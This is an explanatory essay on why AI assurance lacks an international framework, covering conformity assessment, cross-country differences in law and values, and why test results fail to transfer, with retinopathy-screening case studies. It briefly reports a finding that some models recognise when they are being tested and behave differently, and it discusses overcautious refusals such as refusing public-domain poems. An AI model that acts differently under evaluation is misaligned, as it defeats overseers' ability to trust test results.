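# Checking AI systems across countries and cultures: the missing international framework

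## AI assurance and the missing international agreement

AI assurance is the work of assessing whether an AI system meets stated requirements and reporting the result so that others can rely on it. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool needs assurance, and so does a ministry planning a public chatbot, because neither can easily find out alone how the system will behave. The requirements may come from a statute, a technical standard, a contract or a company's own rules. There is not yet an agreed international arrangement for checking that an AI system works acceptably under the laws, languages, institutions and customs of each country where people use it.

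People use AI systems in many places that the checks on those systems were not designed for. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The report also says that more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Most countries depend on systems that they can neither build nor inspect. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias notes that India and Brazil rank second and third in visits to ChatGPT. Yet most assurance methods come from advanced economies and were developed mainly in English, around the risks most common there.

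### From a written requirement to a certificate

Most of the vocabulary of AI assurance comes from the older practice of checking manufactured goods, such as electric kettles, where the parts of the process are easier to see.

Someone has to define what a safe kettle is, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2024) has done so in a standard for household appliances that heat liquids. The latest edition introduces limits on surface temperature, adds requirements for the strength of kettle handles and specifies the liquid (salt water) that a laboratory must use in the spillage test. These are "specified requirements", which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as needs or expectations that someone has stated. The IEC publishes that vocabulary jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

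A laboratory then tests a sample kettle by determining one or more of its characteristics using a set procedure. People who work on AI usually call the equivalent step an evaluation, meaning a test or study that produces evidence about how a system behaves. An audit is broader, because the auditor gathers relevant information about a product, process or organisation and judges it against requirements fixed beforehand. An auditor at the kettle factory might check whether every kettle on the line has the same wiring as the sample. In AI, the two terms overlap. For example, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a "technical audit" that includes testing a model's performance.

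If the results satisfy an independent body, it issues a certificate. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, certification is a statement by a third party, someone who is independent of the maker and has no interest as a user of the product. A maker that makes such a statement about its own kettle issues a declaration. A retailer that checks kettles before buying them is a second party, and the vocabulary has no special word for its statement. A certificate alone carries no legal guarantee.

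A certificate is worth little if the body that issued it is incompetent, so accreditation bodies examine laboratories and certifiers. Accreditation is a formal statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in particular tasks. All of these activities are forms of conformity assessment, which covers any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Because products change, certifiers repeat some of the checks at intervals, a practice called surveillance. They keep the certificate valid if the product still complies and suspend or withdraw it if not.

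A kettle's test certificates can also be recognised abroad. IECEE, the IEC's system for assessing electrical equipment, approves national certification bodies, which use testing laboratories and recognise one another's results. Where a country's rules differ from the international standard, its representatives declare the difference and the assessors take it into account. According to *IECEE-CB Certification*, published by the Chinese certification body CQC, 54 member countries recognise its test certificates. The system still needs maintenance. On 16 November 2026, the worldwide association of accreditation bodies and the IEC agreed to encourage joint assessments and reduce duplicated work (Global ACI, 2026).

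### Where the chain is weak for AI

The UK government reported in September 2025 that technical standards for AI are still developing, which leaves it unclear what standards AI systems, or the firms that assess them, should meet. A limit on surface temperature is a number, but Dias notes that definitions of "fairness" and "privacy" can vary between countries and within them. Someone has to settle on a definition before a laboratory can measure whether a system meets either requirement.

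According to the United Nations panel, models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and some can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The panel adds that developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own products. A language model in a laboratory also lacks the instructions, tools, interface, users and surrounding institution that will shape its behaviour in a clinic or a tax office. The panel concludes that evaluators must examine the model together with all of these, as a deployed system, and never the model alone. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for telecommunications, reports a similar observation from participants in a 2025 ITU workshop, who said that many systems excel in laboratories but struggle in actual use.

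British AI assurance firms told their government that they had trouble finding staff with the full range of skills, and that clients often withheld information the firms needed to do the job properly. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but the government found their quality hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, had issued any. The government decided that the market was not yet mature enough to gain the full benefit of accrediting assurance firms or certifying their methods. UKAS has since been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Such certificates are useful, but they concern how a company organises its work, and a well-run company can still release a system that fails in a particular language, such as Tamil.

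Surveillance of certified products may be the part of assurance under most strain. A kettle model stays the same for years, but AI models "now update weekly", according to the ITU workshop's record, so a certificate renewed once a year soon describes a system no longer in use. Some groups have tried rolling audits but seldom share the data.

The requirement is probably still the place to begin, because the other links depend on it. Nobody can confirm that a laboratory is competent to test for a property that nobody has specified. The UK government says accreditation will do little in the near term because suitable standards are few and narrow in scope.

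### Jurisdiction and social context

A jurisdiction is a territory or body of law within which one set of legal rules applies. Social context is the language, customs, institutions and living conditions in which people use a system. The distinction hardly matters for a kettle, because its requirements change mostly at national borders. The IEC notes that health, labour or water authorities in a country may add their own rules. The distinction matters for AI because a jurisdiction can contain several social contexts and a social context can span several jurisdictions.

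India has more than 120 languages, 22 of them official. It also has caste discrimination, which the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test of bias in language models, does not cover. The benchmark covers nine kinds of bias, including bias by religion, race, gender and economic position. A model could do well on all nine and still treat people worse because of their caste. Dias reports that Indian assessors have had to adapt the benchmark heavily or write new ones.

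English, Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese are each spoken in many countries with different legal systems. A chatbot that gives a tenant in Madrid sound advice about eviction may give the same advice to a tenant in Bogotá, where it is wrong, and a test of the chatbot's Spanish would not catch the error.

Rules can also differ within a country. New York City forbids employers to use automated tools for employment decisions unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) compares this rule with the US federal level, which had no law of its own for systems such as language models when the paper was written. A finding that a hiring tool is acceptable "in the United States" would therefore not be enough for a New York City employer, who would still need to confirm that the tool had been audited.

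Contextual fit is the degree to which a system's behaviour suits the law and the social context of the place where people use it. Legal fit and social fit are separate questions, so for a test result to be useful elsewhere, assessors must record both which legal rules they applied and whose language and circumstances the test covered.

### What an agreed framework would have to contain

The kettle's passage from standard to foreign shop shelf suggests five parts that an international framework for AI could not do without.

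1. A way to state requirements that may differ by country. Electrical safety has a common standard with declared national differences. AI would need something similar, with room for differences inside a country as well.
2. Comparable test methods, so that a score of 90% from one laboratory and 90% from another refer to the same behaviour under the same conditions.
3. Competent assessors, which means people with the skills and the access to examine a system, and some means of confirming that they have both.
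4. Acceptance of results abroad. Countries can arrange this by mutual recognition, an agreement to accept test results or certificates issued in one another's territory.
5. Checks after release, because the system changes and so do the law and the society around it.

A regulator can accept another country's measurement of how often an AI system makes a certain error and still decide for itself how many such errors are too many. But it can sensibly rely on that measurement only if it knows how the foreign laboratory made it and has grounds to think the staff competent. Countries can therefore hardly accept each other's results until they have comparable methods and competent assessors.

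It is harder to say how much national difference such a framework can allow. Even for electrical goods, IECEE considers it essential that national standards are "reasonably harmonized" with the international ones. If each country declared dozens of differences, manufacturers would again have to test their products in every country. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, makes balancing standardisation and customisation its first step, to allow for different languages, cultures and norms, but it does not say where the balance lies. One reason to doubt that a common framework is possible is that countries may differ on the requirements that matter most for AI.

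### The evidence that no such framework exists

The broadest evidence comes from the UN's scientific panel, which reviewed corporate, national and international rules in July 2026 and found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes. These instruments are fragmented and mostly at company level, and their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some have no means of measurement, and others track only inputs. The panel also found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions. It described the existing venues for discussion, including the AI summits, the standards bodies and the network of national safety institutes, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

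CQC issues certificates against more than 1,500 electrical standards within one working scheme. A dataset that Faveri and colleagues cite lists some 1,400 international standards on AI and related matters, so the number of standards need not be the obstacle. For electrical standards, manufacturers can use a shared procedure to find out which standard applies, who may test against it and who will honour the result. In AI, Faveri and colleagues found, firms do not know which standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

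The 2025 ITU workshop explained in more detail why test results are hard to compare across borders. ISO, the ITU, the OECD, the US standards institute NIST and others each have their own vocabulary for risk, control and evidence. These vocabularies only partly overlap, and translating between them is slow and error-prone. Dozens of benchmarks exist, but most measure accuracy or speed, and the laboratories that run deeper safety evaluations rarely use compatible protocols. As a modest step, participants suggested mapping the existing terms into a single open glossary. They also heard about an initiative, led by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, that aims to link academic, corporate and national laboratories under a common protocol, so that a test run in Nairobi would carry the same weight in New York. The workshop record reflects the judgement of those who attended rather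 than survey evidence, but it agrees with what the UN panel found about comparability a year later.

Country-level evidence is consistent with this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined how ready 24 countries were to govern the most capable AI systems, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, which are directly relevant to checks after release. The Conference, an international organisation based in China, and its partners caution that the findings are not a ranking and do not apply to countries outside the sample. The study would also miss any government activity that was not made public.

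Countries have not agreed on a complete international framework, but partial arrangements exist. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts eleven jurisdictions that have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies that test models. Several of these bodies have run tests together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The World Internet Conference records that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

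The newest arrangement is a declaration that nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to "establishing" a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which implies that no such framework exists yet. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. That would be real progress on comparable methods. However, the declaration is mainly about dangerous misuse and loss of control, and has little to do with whether a system suits the law and customs of Sierra Leone, one of the signatories. The governments do not agree to accept one another's test results, and the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the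 leading general-purpose models, did not sign.

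## What counts as appropriate behaviour when laws and values differ

An assessor who reports that an AI system works appropriately in Kenya or Japan may mean that it performs its task, obeys local law, is acceptable to the people it affects, or suits the institution using it. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another, so anyone who wants to rely on the finding in a different country has to know which standard the assessor applied.

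### Four meanings of "works appropriately"

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the Network encountered this difference when they tested two models in ten languages. One prompt concerned exploiting patented medical devices in other markets to get a lower price. A model that gives useful instructions completes its task, and patients who cannot afford the device may welcome the answer, but the instructions may also help someone infringe a patent. The Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese answers thought some of the models' failures were due to prompts like this one, which mix a bad aim with a good one.

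Another prompt was about becoming a digital art tracer, someone who traces other artists' work. Neither model suggested anything illegal, but their answers were unacceptable under the test's guidelines because they didn't mention that tracing might wrong the original artist.

Politeness also complicates the question, because the person reading an answer and the people it affects may want different things from it. When models declined harmful requests in Farsi, they often began with an explanation or offered a lawful alternative without saying no outright, perhaps because many Farsi speakers find a blunt refusal impolite. On denying girls an education, the English answer condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer disagreed only gently, noting that girls could benefit from education. The Farsi answer passed under the guidelines, but the reviewer worried that it could reinforce sexism.

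Whether an AI system suits an institution depends on the institution's procedures. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* (Probasco and Curlee, 2023) describes the Canadian principle of procedural fairness, which entitles anyone who applies for a government decision to an impartial decision-maker, a hearing and reasons. A tool that accurately predicts which applicants qualify for a benefit, but cannot explain any single result, would be of little use to a Canadian ministry.

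### Whether a chatbot may help copy *The Waste Land*

Of the four, obedience to law can be hard to check even though statutes are public, because laws differ between countries. The Network's test included a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to see whether a model would assist with copyright infringement. The Canadian team translated its prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so copying the poem there was not infringement and the model had no reason to refuse on that ground.

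The date is correct, although the current statute would give a different one. Eliot died in January 1965. The Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985), as amended, protects a work until 70 years after the end of the year of the author's death, which would be the end of 2035. The earlier wording of the Government of Canada's *Term of copyright* (2002) allowed only 50 years, which ran out at the end of 2015. Canada switched to the longer term on 30 December 2022, and CARL (2023), the country's association of research libraries, explains that the change does not affect works already in the public domain.

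The United Kingdom also moved from 50 years to 70, but revived expired copyrights. According to the Harry Ransom Center, an archive at the University of Texas, published works by writers who died between 1926 and 1945, including Virginia Woolf's, came back into copyright there on 1 January 1996. The copyright in Eliot's works had never lapsed, and under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (1988) it lasts until the end of 2035.

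The United States measures copyright in older works from publication, not from the author's death. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* appeared in 1922, and its 75 years of protection ended at the close of 1997. In October 1998 Congress added 20 years to copyrights still in force, which covered Eliot's later poems but not this one. Emory University's *Works from 1930 Enter the US Public Domain* (2026) records that his "Ash Wednesday", from 1930, became free to copy only on 1 January 2026.

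| Place | Term that applies to *The Waste Land* | Free to copy from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 years from publication | 1 January 1998 |
| Canada | Author's life plus 50 years | 1 January 2016 |
| Hong Kong | Author's life plus 50 years | 1 January 2016 |
| United Kingdom | Author's life plus 70 years | 1 January 2036 |

In December 2026, a model that refuses to reproduce "Ash Wednesday" for a reader in Toronto is too cautious, but the same refusal in London is defensible because copying the whole poem there generally requires permission. The right answer also depends on the date, so an answer key for the poem that was correct in Chicago in December 2025 was wrong a month later.

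Eliot's copyright status happens to be the same in Canada and Hong Kong, so the mismatch between the prompt's setting and the judge's did no harm in that respect, though it easily could have. CLIC's *How long does copyright last?*, from a Hong Kong legal information service, gives the example of an author who died in July 1973, whose copyright there expired at the end of 2023. In Canada, the same author's work would stay in copyright until the end of 2043. A prompt about copying it would therefore have opposite correct answers in the prompt's setting and the judge's.

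A model can avoid some of this trouble by giving a conditional answer. For example, Project Gutenberg's edition of Eliot's *The Waste Land* (1998) tells readers outside the United States to check their own country's law. This advice is accurate everywhere, but readers still have to find out what their law says. It also addresses only the legal question. A Canadian student who hands in Eliot's lines as her own infringes no copyright but probably breaks her university's rules. The Network's criteria conflated the two issues by listing plagiarism as an example of an intellectual property violation.

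### Caste and the choice of categories

A missing category is harder to spot than a faulty test item, such as the poem, because it produces no score. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), for example, has no questions about caste. It gives a model a short story about two people and asks something the story does not settle, such as which of them committed a crime. A model that keeps picking the person from the stereotyped group shows bias.

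BBQ's questions on religion and economic position cannot substitute for questions about caste. A Dalit, a member of the castes that others long treated as "untouchable", may be wealthy and may share a religion with the neighbours who discriminate against her. India's constitution prohibits caste discrimination. Seattle banned it in 2023, so a hiring tool with an excellent BBQ score could still break the law there.

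Other lists have different gaps. China's national safety standard for generative AI, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), names discrimination by regional origin and occupation, neither of which is a BBQ category. The standard doesn't name sexual orientation or physical appearance, which BBQ covers, as Dias notes. Its list ends with "other types" of discrimination, which might include caste, but testers would have to think of caste themselves.

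One could combine the lists, and for caste that seems plainly right. But including a category in a bias test implies that it is wrong to treat people differently on that ground. Governments that punish homosexuality would presumably not accept a test that marks a system down for bias against gay people.

### When countries define the same principle differently

The problem remains even when countries agree on a principle. Probasco and Curlee, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared official guidance from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six terms recurred in the documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. All five countries also wanted people to know when they are dealing with an AI system, although Canada waived this for decisions with brief and reversible effects.

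Countries differ in what exactly they ask developers to build. On explainability, Japan's guidance leaves explanations to be worked out case by case, while Australia's includes users, creators, legal representatives and the public in the audience for them. British guidance covers the staff who rely on a system as well as outside auditors, asks developers to consider children, and recommends that people be able to discuss a decision with a competent person. Canada expects an explanation of the training data, which another country might not want disclosed for reasons of privacy or security. On privacy, only the United States includes intellectual property, and only the United Kingdom tells developers to keep personal data to the minimum they need.

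The meaning of fairness varies even more. Four of the countries connected it with discrimination, but only Japan named the groups to protect. Canada instead used procedural fairness, which concerns how an official reaches a decision.

Two countries that define fairness as the absence of discrimination may still have to choose between incompatible measures of it. Probasco and Curlee recall a 2016 dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and the company Northpointe over an algorithm that courts used in bail and sentencing. Suppose a tool flags people it expects to reoffend in two groups of 100, where 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. It will then wrongly flag 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not have reoffended (20%), but only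 4 of the 80 in the second (5%).

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. As long as the groups' reoffending rates differ, no imperfect tool can make all these figures equal. Even if two countries agreed on every measurement, one that cared most about the reliability of a flag would pass this tool, while one that cared most about wrongful flags would fail it.

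Probasco and Curlee do not regard the differences they found as substantial disagreements, but they expect trouble later, when countries build detailed rules on the definitions. Their comparison is limited because it sets binding directives beside voluntary frameworks. The British guidance is also far more detailed than the rest, so a point may be missing from another country's document only because that document is short. Five wealthy allies are a narrow sample, and a wider one would probably show larger differences.

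### Political content in China and the United States

Governments' definitions of appropriate behaviour conflict most directly over politics. China's standard, in force since November 2025, lists 31 safety risks for training data and generated content. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", including promoting terrorism, inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. In CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of an earlier draft, the editors wrote that some of the risks, such as disclosing personal information, are widely recognised abroad, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet.

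To measure compliance with the standard, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. In separate tests of refusal, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one bank, built around political and discriminatory content, and no more than 5% of those in another, which includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a model therefore has to discuss the permitted subjects, including politics, without producing forbidden content.

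The legal force of these numbers is less clear. The standard puts the methods in an appendix that it describes as for reference. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which examined a draft, explains that regulations issued in 2023 govern the services directly and that the security requirements support those regulations. CSET's translators also question how far the government can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

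By contrast, US federal agencies may buy only language models developed to be truthful and ideologically neutral, under President Trump's July executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order builds on an earlier one that Probasco and Curlee included in their comparison. The July order defines a neutral model as one that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It includes unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it associates with DEI.

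In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. Agencies must obtain basic documents about a model and may ask for more, such as the results of tests that use paired prompts on political topics. Vought set no pass mark, and his instructions lapse after two years unless his office extends them. Agencies have been writing the principles into their own purchasing rules, as the Department of Energy did in *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

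The two sets of rules are not equivalent. China's apply to services for the public and restrict what citizens can read. The American order governs what the federal government buys and expressly advises hesitation about regulating private products. It also lets vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's instructions or other documentation. But by naming one group of ideas as its example of dogma, the US government has taken a position on what neutrality means. Defenders can reply that the order only forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements that users did not ask for and cannot readily see.

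A full and accurate answer to a question about the Chinese army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989 would satisfy the American demand for historical accuracy but would probably fail in China. Developers can give a model different instructions and filters in each country, but a test result then applies only to the version that the assessor examined. Vought also allows agencies to ask vendors about changes they made to comply with another government's regulations, so an American buyer might have more questions about a model that had passed in China.

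Even the word "bias" causes confusion. A BBQ score measures how much a model relies on social stereotypes, while the paired political prompts test for partisan leanings. A foreign buyer would learn very little from a certificate that called a model "unbiased" without naming the test.

### How far moral judgements vary

Governments' rules are an imperfect guide to what the people living under them think. The best-known attempt to ask people directly is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked whom it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed some 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, people tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied, and countries fell into three clusters, labelled Western, Eastern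 and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

The visitors had chosen to take part, so they did not represent their countries' populations. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, made the deeper criticism that the website forced people to choose between victims. When Bigman and Gray offered the option of treating the potential victims equally, most people preferred it. Part of the apparent disagreement about whose life counts for more may therefore come from the survey's design.

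Later studies suggest that moral judgements differ between countries more in degree than in kind. Awad and colleagues (2020) put three versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death would save several others, to 70,000 people in 42 countries. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, but the share who accepted each one varied considerably. Bago and colleagues (2022), working in 45 countries, found in all three clusters of countries that people were less willing to accept a sacrifice that required physical force. They found no strong link between these judgements and how collectivist or individualist people were.

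Chatbots rarely have to decide whom a car should hit, so these results apply to them only loosely. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) is closer to ordinary use. It records 1,500 people from 75 countries talking to 21 language models and rating the answers. Which models ranked highest depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. A national average may hide similar variation, including the views of the minorities whom an AI system is most likely to treat badly.

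### A universal minimum and its critics

If laws conflict and moral judgements differ at least in degree, one response is to look for a minimum standard that every system must meet everywhere. The most developed version rests on human rights, as does the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The argument has five steps.

1. People have certain rights wherever they live, including rights to life, privacy, free expression and equal treatment.
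2. AI systems can infringe those rights or help someone else to do so.
3. States have accepted legal duties to protect them, and companies have a responsibility to respect them.
4. Nobody can prevent a failure without looking for it, so these duties include checking AI systems.
5. Because the rights are the same everywhere, some of the checks should be too.

Dias supplies much of the third and fourth steps, treating AI assurance as a form of human rights due diligence. States' duties come from treaties such as the UN covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, and companies' responsibility comes from the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. The third step is weak in practice because China has signed but not ratified the first covenant, and the United States has done the same with the second. The fifth step is probably the weakest logically,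 because a shared right does not by itself produce a shared test; five allies that all valued privacy could not agree on what it covers.

Critics doubt that such a minimum would be universal, because the people who write it would tend to look for the harms they know. Dias observes that Western tests of toxic language can miss hateful speech expressed in local code words. The American Anthropological Association raised a similar concern in 1947, when it warned the United Nations against a declaration of rights that reflected only the values of Western Europe and America. Some concerns also belong to communities more than to individuals. Pacific Island nations want AI models to include indigenous languages and data in a way that respects indigenous peoples' self-determination, but a test for leaks of personal data would not show whether a community had agreed to the use of its language.

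Defenders of the minimum have a fairly good reply on caste. The covenant on civil and political rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include social origin, birth and "other status", which can reasonably cover caste. Caste was left out later, when researchers in one country turned the idea of equal treatment into test questions. On this view, the right can stand, and the remedy is to have more people write the tests. But the imbalance of power would remain, because someone would still have to decide which tests belong in the minimum.

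The opposite objection is that purely local standards would let a government define repression as appropriate behaviour. Under the Chinese refusal test, a chatbot works well if it reliably declines to discuss forbidden political ideas. But the people a censor silences are as much a part of the local context as the censor. The survey evidence cannot settle the matter in the government's favour either, because rights exist partly to protect people from what a majority finds acceptable.

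Defenders of local standards can answer that most differences between countries, such as the length of copyright, have nothing to do with repression. They can also point out that the covenant permits some limits on speech, for example to protect national security or public order. But those limits must be necessary as well as lawful. Governments and their critics will disagree about what is necessary, and an AI testing laboratory has no authority to decide between them.

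The laboratory can, however, report separately how often a chatbot refuses political questions, whether that rate satisfies Chinese rules, and whether the refusals meet a stated standard of free expression. Governments seem most likely to agree on a common minimum for failures that few of them would openly defend, such as leaking medical records or helping someone plan a murder. For political speech, they might at best agree on how to measure what a system does.

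## Why a system that works in one place can fail in another

Two countries may agree on exactly what an AI system should do and still be unable to rely on each other's tests, because a finding from one setting may not transfer to another. This can happen even when the first test was honest and competent, since its result depends on the test cases as well as on the system.

### Error in the test and error in the clinic

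A test score is an average over the cases that happened to be in the test. Write x for an input, such as a photograph of an eye, and y for the correct answer. The system f gives the answer f(x), and L(f(x), y) is the cost of that answer, which in the simplest version is 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. P(x, y) is the share of cases in the test population with input x and correct answer y. Q(x, y) is the same share in the place where people will use the system. Adding up over all possible cases (Σ) gives the expected errors:

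Error in the test setting = Σ P(x, y) × L(f(x), y)

Error in the new setting = Σ Q(x, y) × L(f(x), y)

Both lines use the same system and the same penalty for each mistake. Only the weights differ, so the error can rise sharply even when nobody changes the software.

A system's overall error rate can differ between places because the mix of cases differs. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 4% of recordings wrong when people speak in a quiet office and 20% when they speak in the street. Its overall error rate is 5.6% if one recording in ten comes from the street and 12% if half do. An assessor who knows both rates and the local mix can calculate the overall rate without a new test.

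The correct answer to the same input may also change from place to place, as when a tenant asks a chatbot about eviction in Bogotá instead of Madrid. This is harder to deal with because more testing in Madrid would never reveal the problem, so somebody has to find out the correct answers in Bogotá.

The two formulas also leave out what people do with the output, which may differ from place to place. If a tool correctly detects a diseased eye but the patient cannot reach a surgeon, the error is zero, but the patient may still go blind. To include this, one would replace L(f(x), y) with the loss that results from what staff and patients actually do after seeing the output. A laboratory can measure the tool's error but usually has to guess at this loss.

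### How rarity changes the meaning of a positive result

A system's results can become less trustworthy in a new place even when the system performs just as well, and medical screening is a clear example. A screening tool's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity might screen 1,000 people in each of two places.

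| | Where 20% have the disease | Where 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged (90% of them) | 180 | 18 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged (5% of them) | 40 | 49 |
| All positive results | 220 | 67 |
| Positive results that are right | 82% | 27% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, which equals sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)), where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of people who have the disease. When the disease is rare, there are so many healthy people that false alarms can outnumber true cases even if the false alarm rate is small.

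However, the tool makes fewer mistakes overall in the second place, 51 per 1,000 people compared with 60 in the first (20 missed cases and 40 false alarms). A buyer who compared only overall error rates would think the tool worked slightly better in the second place, even though nearly three in four of the people it flagged there were healthy. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a positive result leads to a second photograph, which costs little, or to a day's unpaid travel to a hospital, which may cost the patient a lot.

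Sensitivity and specificity, which the example has so far held constant, often change in a new place because patients may have milder disease or staff may use different equipment. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) describes a test in India of a tool for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness if untreated. The Singapore Eye Research Institute had developed the tool to work from photographs of eyes with dilated pupils. In the Indian study, field workers went house to house and photographed undilated eyes with a handheld camera. Across 11,199 people, the tool's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was about 72% and its specificity about 86%.

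*Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* (2023) describes a different system, which its developers trained on field workers' photographs from 20 Indian sites. It reached 94% sensitivity and 96% specificity, slightly better than one human grader measured against another. The comparison with the Singapore tool favors this system, because its developers tested it on the same kind of photograph they had used to train it. But the result suggests that even poor handheld photographs contain enough information for the task, and that the Singapore tool was trained on the wrong kind.

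### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's retinopathy tool did well on Thai photographs. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The tool found 97% of the cases that needed referral, while human graders found 74%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% compared with their 98%. However, the comparison included only photographs that were clear enough to grade.

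Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, looked at what happened when nurses used the tool. Over eight months, they regularly visited 11 clinics to observe and interview staff. Before they had the tool, nurses photographed patients' eyes and usually emailed the images to an ophthalmologist in batches, then waited one or two weeks for an answer, which the tool was meant to give immediately.

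Lighting varied between clinics, and some photographs came out blurred or partly dark. The tool's designers had set it to reject low-quality images, a sensible precaution against wrong diagnoses. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reported that the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid leave. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye and that the trip was unnecessary. They also lost time retaking photographs or trying to edit them.

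The tool also had to send each image over the internet for processing, and several clinics had poor connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that staff could screen only ten in the first two hours.

A test on stored images would not have revealed any of these problems, but not all of them were permanent. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede describes how the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the unreadable images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This reduced the burden on patients without changing the tool. Several nurses also told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings of photographs, and that they hoped the tool would support those readings.

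A screening tool can be accurate in clinics that still refer many patients. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020 and found the tool 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. A retina specialist checked every image as a precaution. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons that included unreadable photographs and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy.

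The Thai fieldwork is now old, and some of the obstacles it described have technical solutions. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* covers a system in Pune, India, that runs on a phone-based camera without an internet connection. The system detected 99.3% of patients with any retinal disease, with a specificity of 95.7%. Working offline removes the slow upload but doesn't shorten patients' journeys to a specialist.

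### Eye screening in India

The best evidence on routine use of Google's tool comes from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where Aravind Eye Hospitals has used it to screen more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked its performance there. The researchers drew photographs at random about once a quarter between January 2019 and July 2023, ending up with one from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed.

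For severe retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The tool rated four severe cases as only moderate, but it also refers moderate cases, so it referred every patient with severe disease in a gradable photograph. For a broader category of sight-threatening disease, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina, the tool failed to refer 3.7% of cases.

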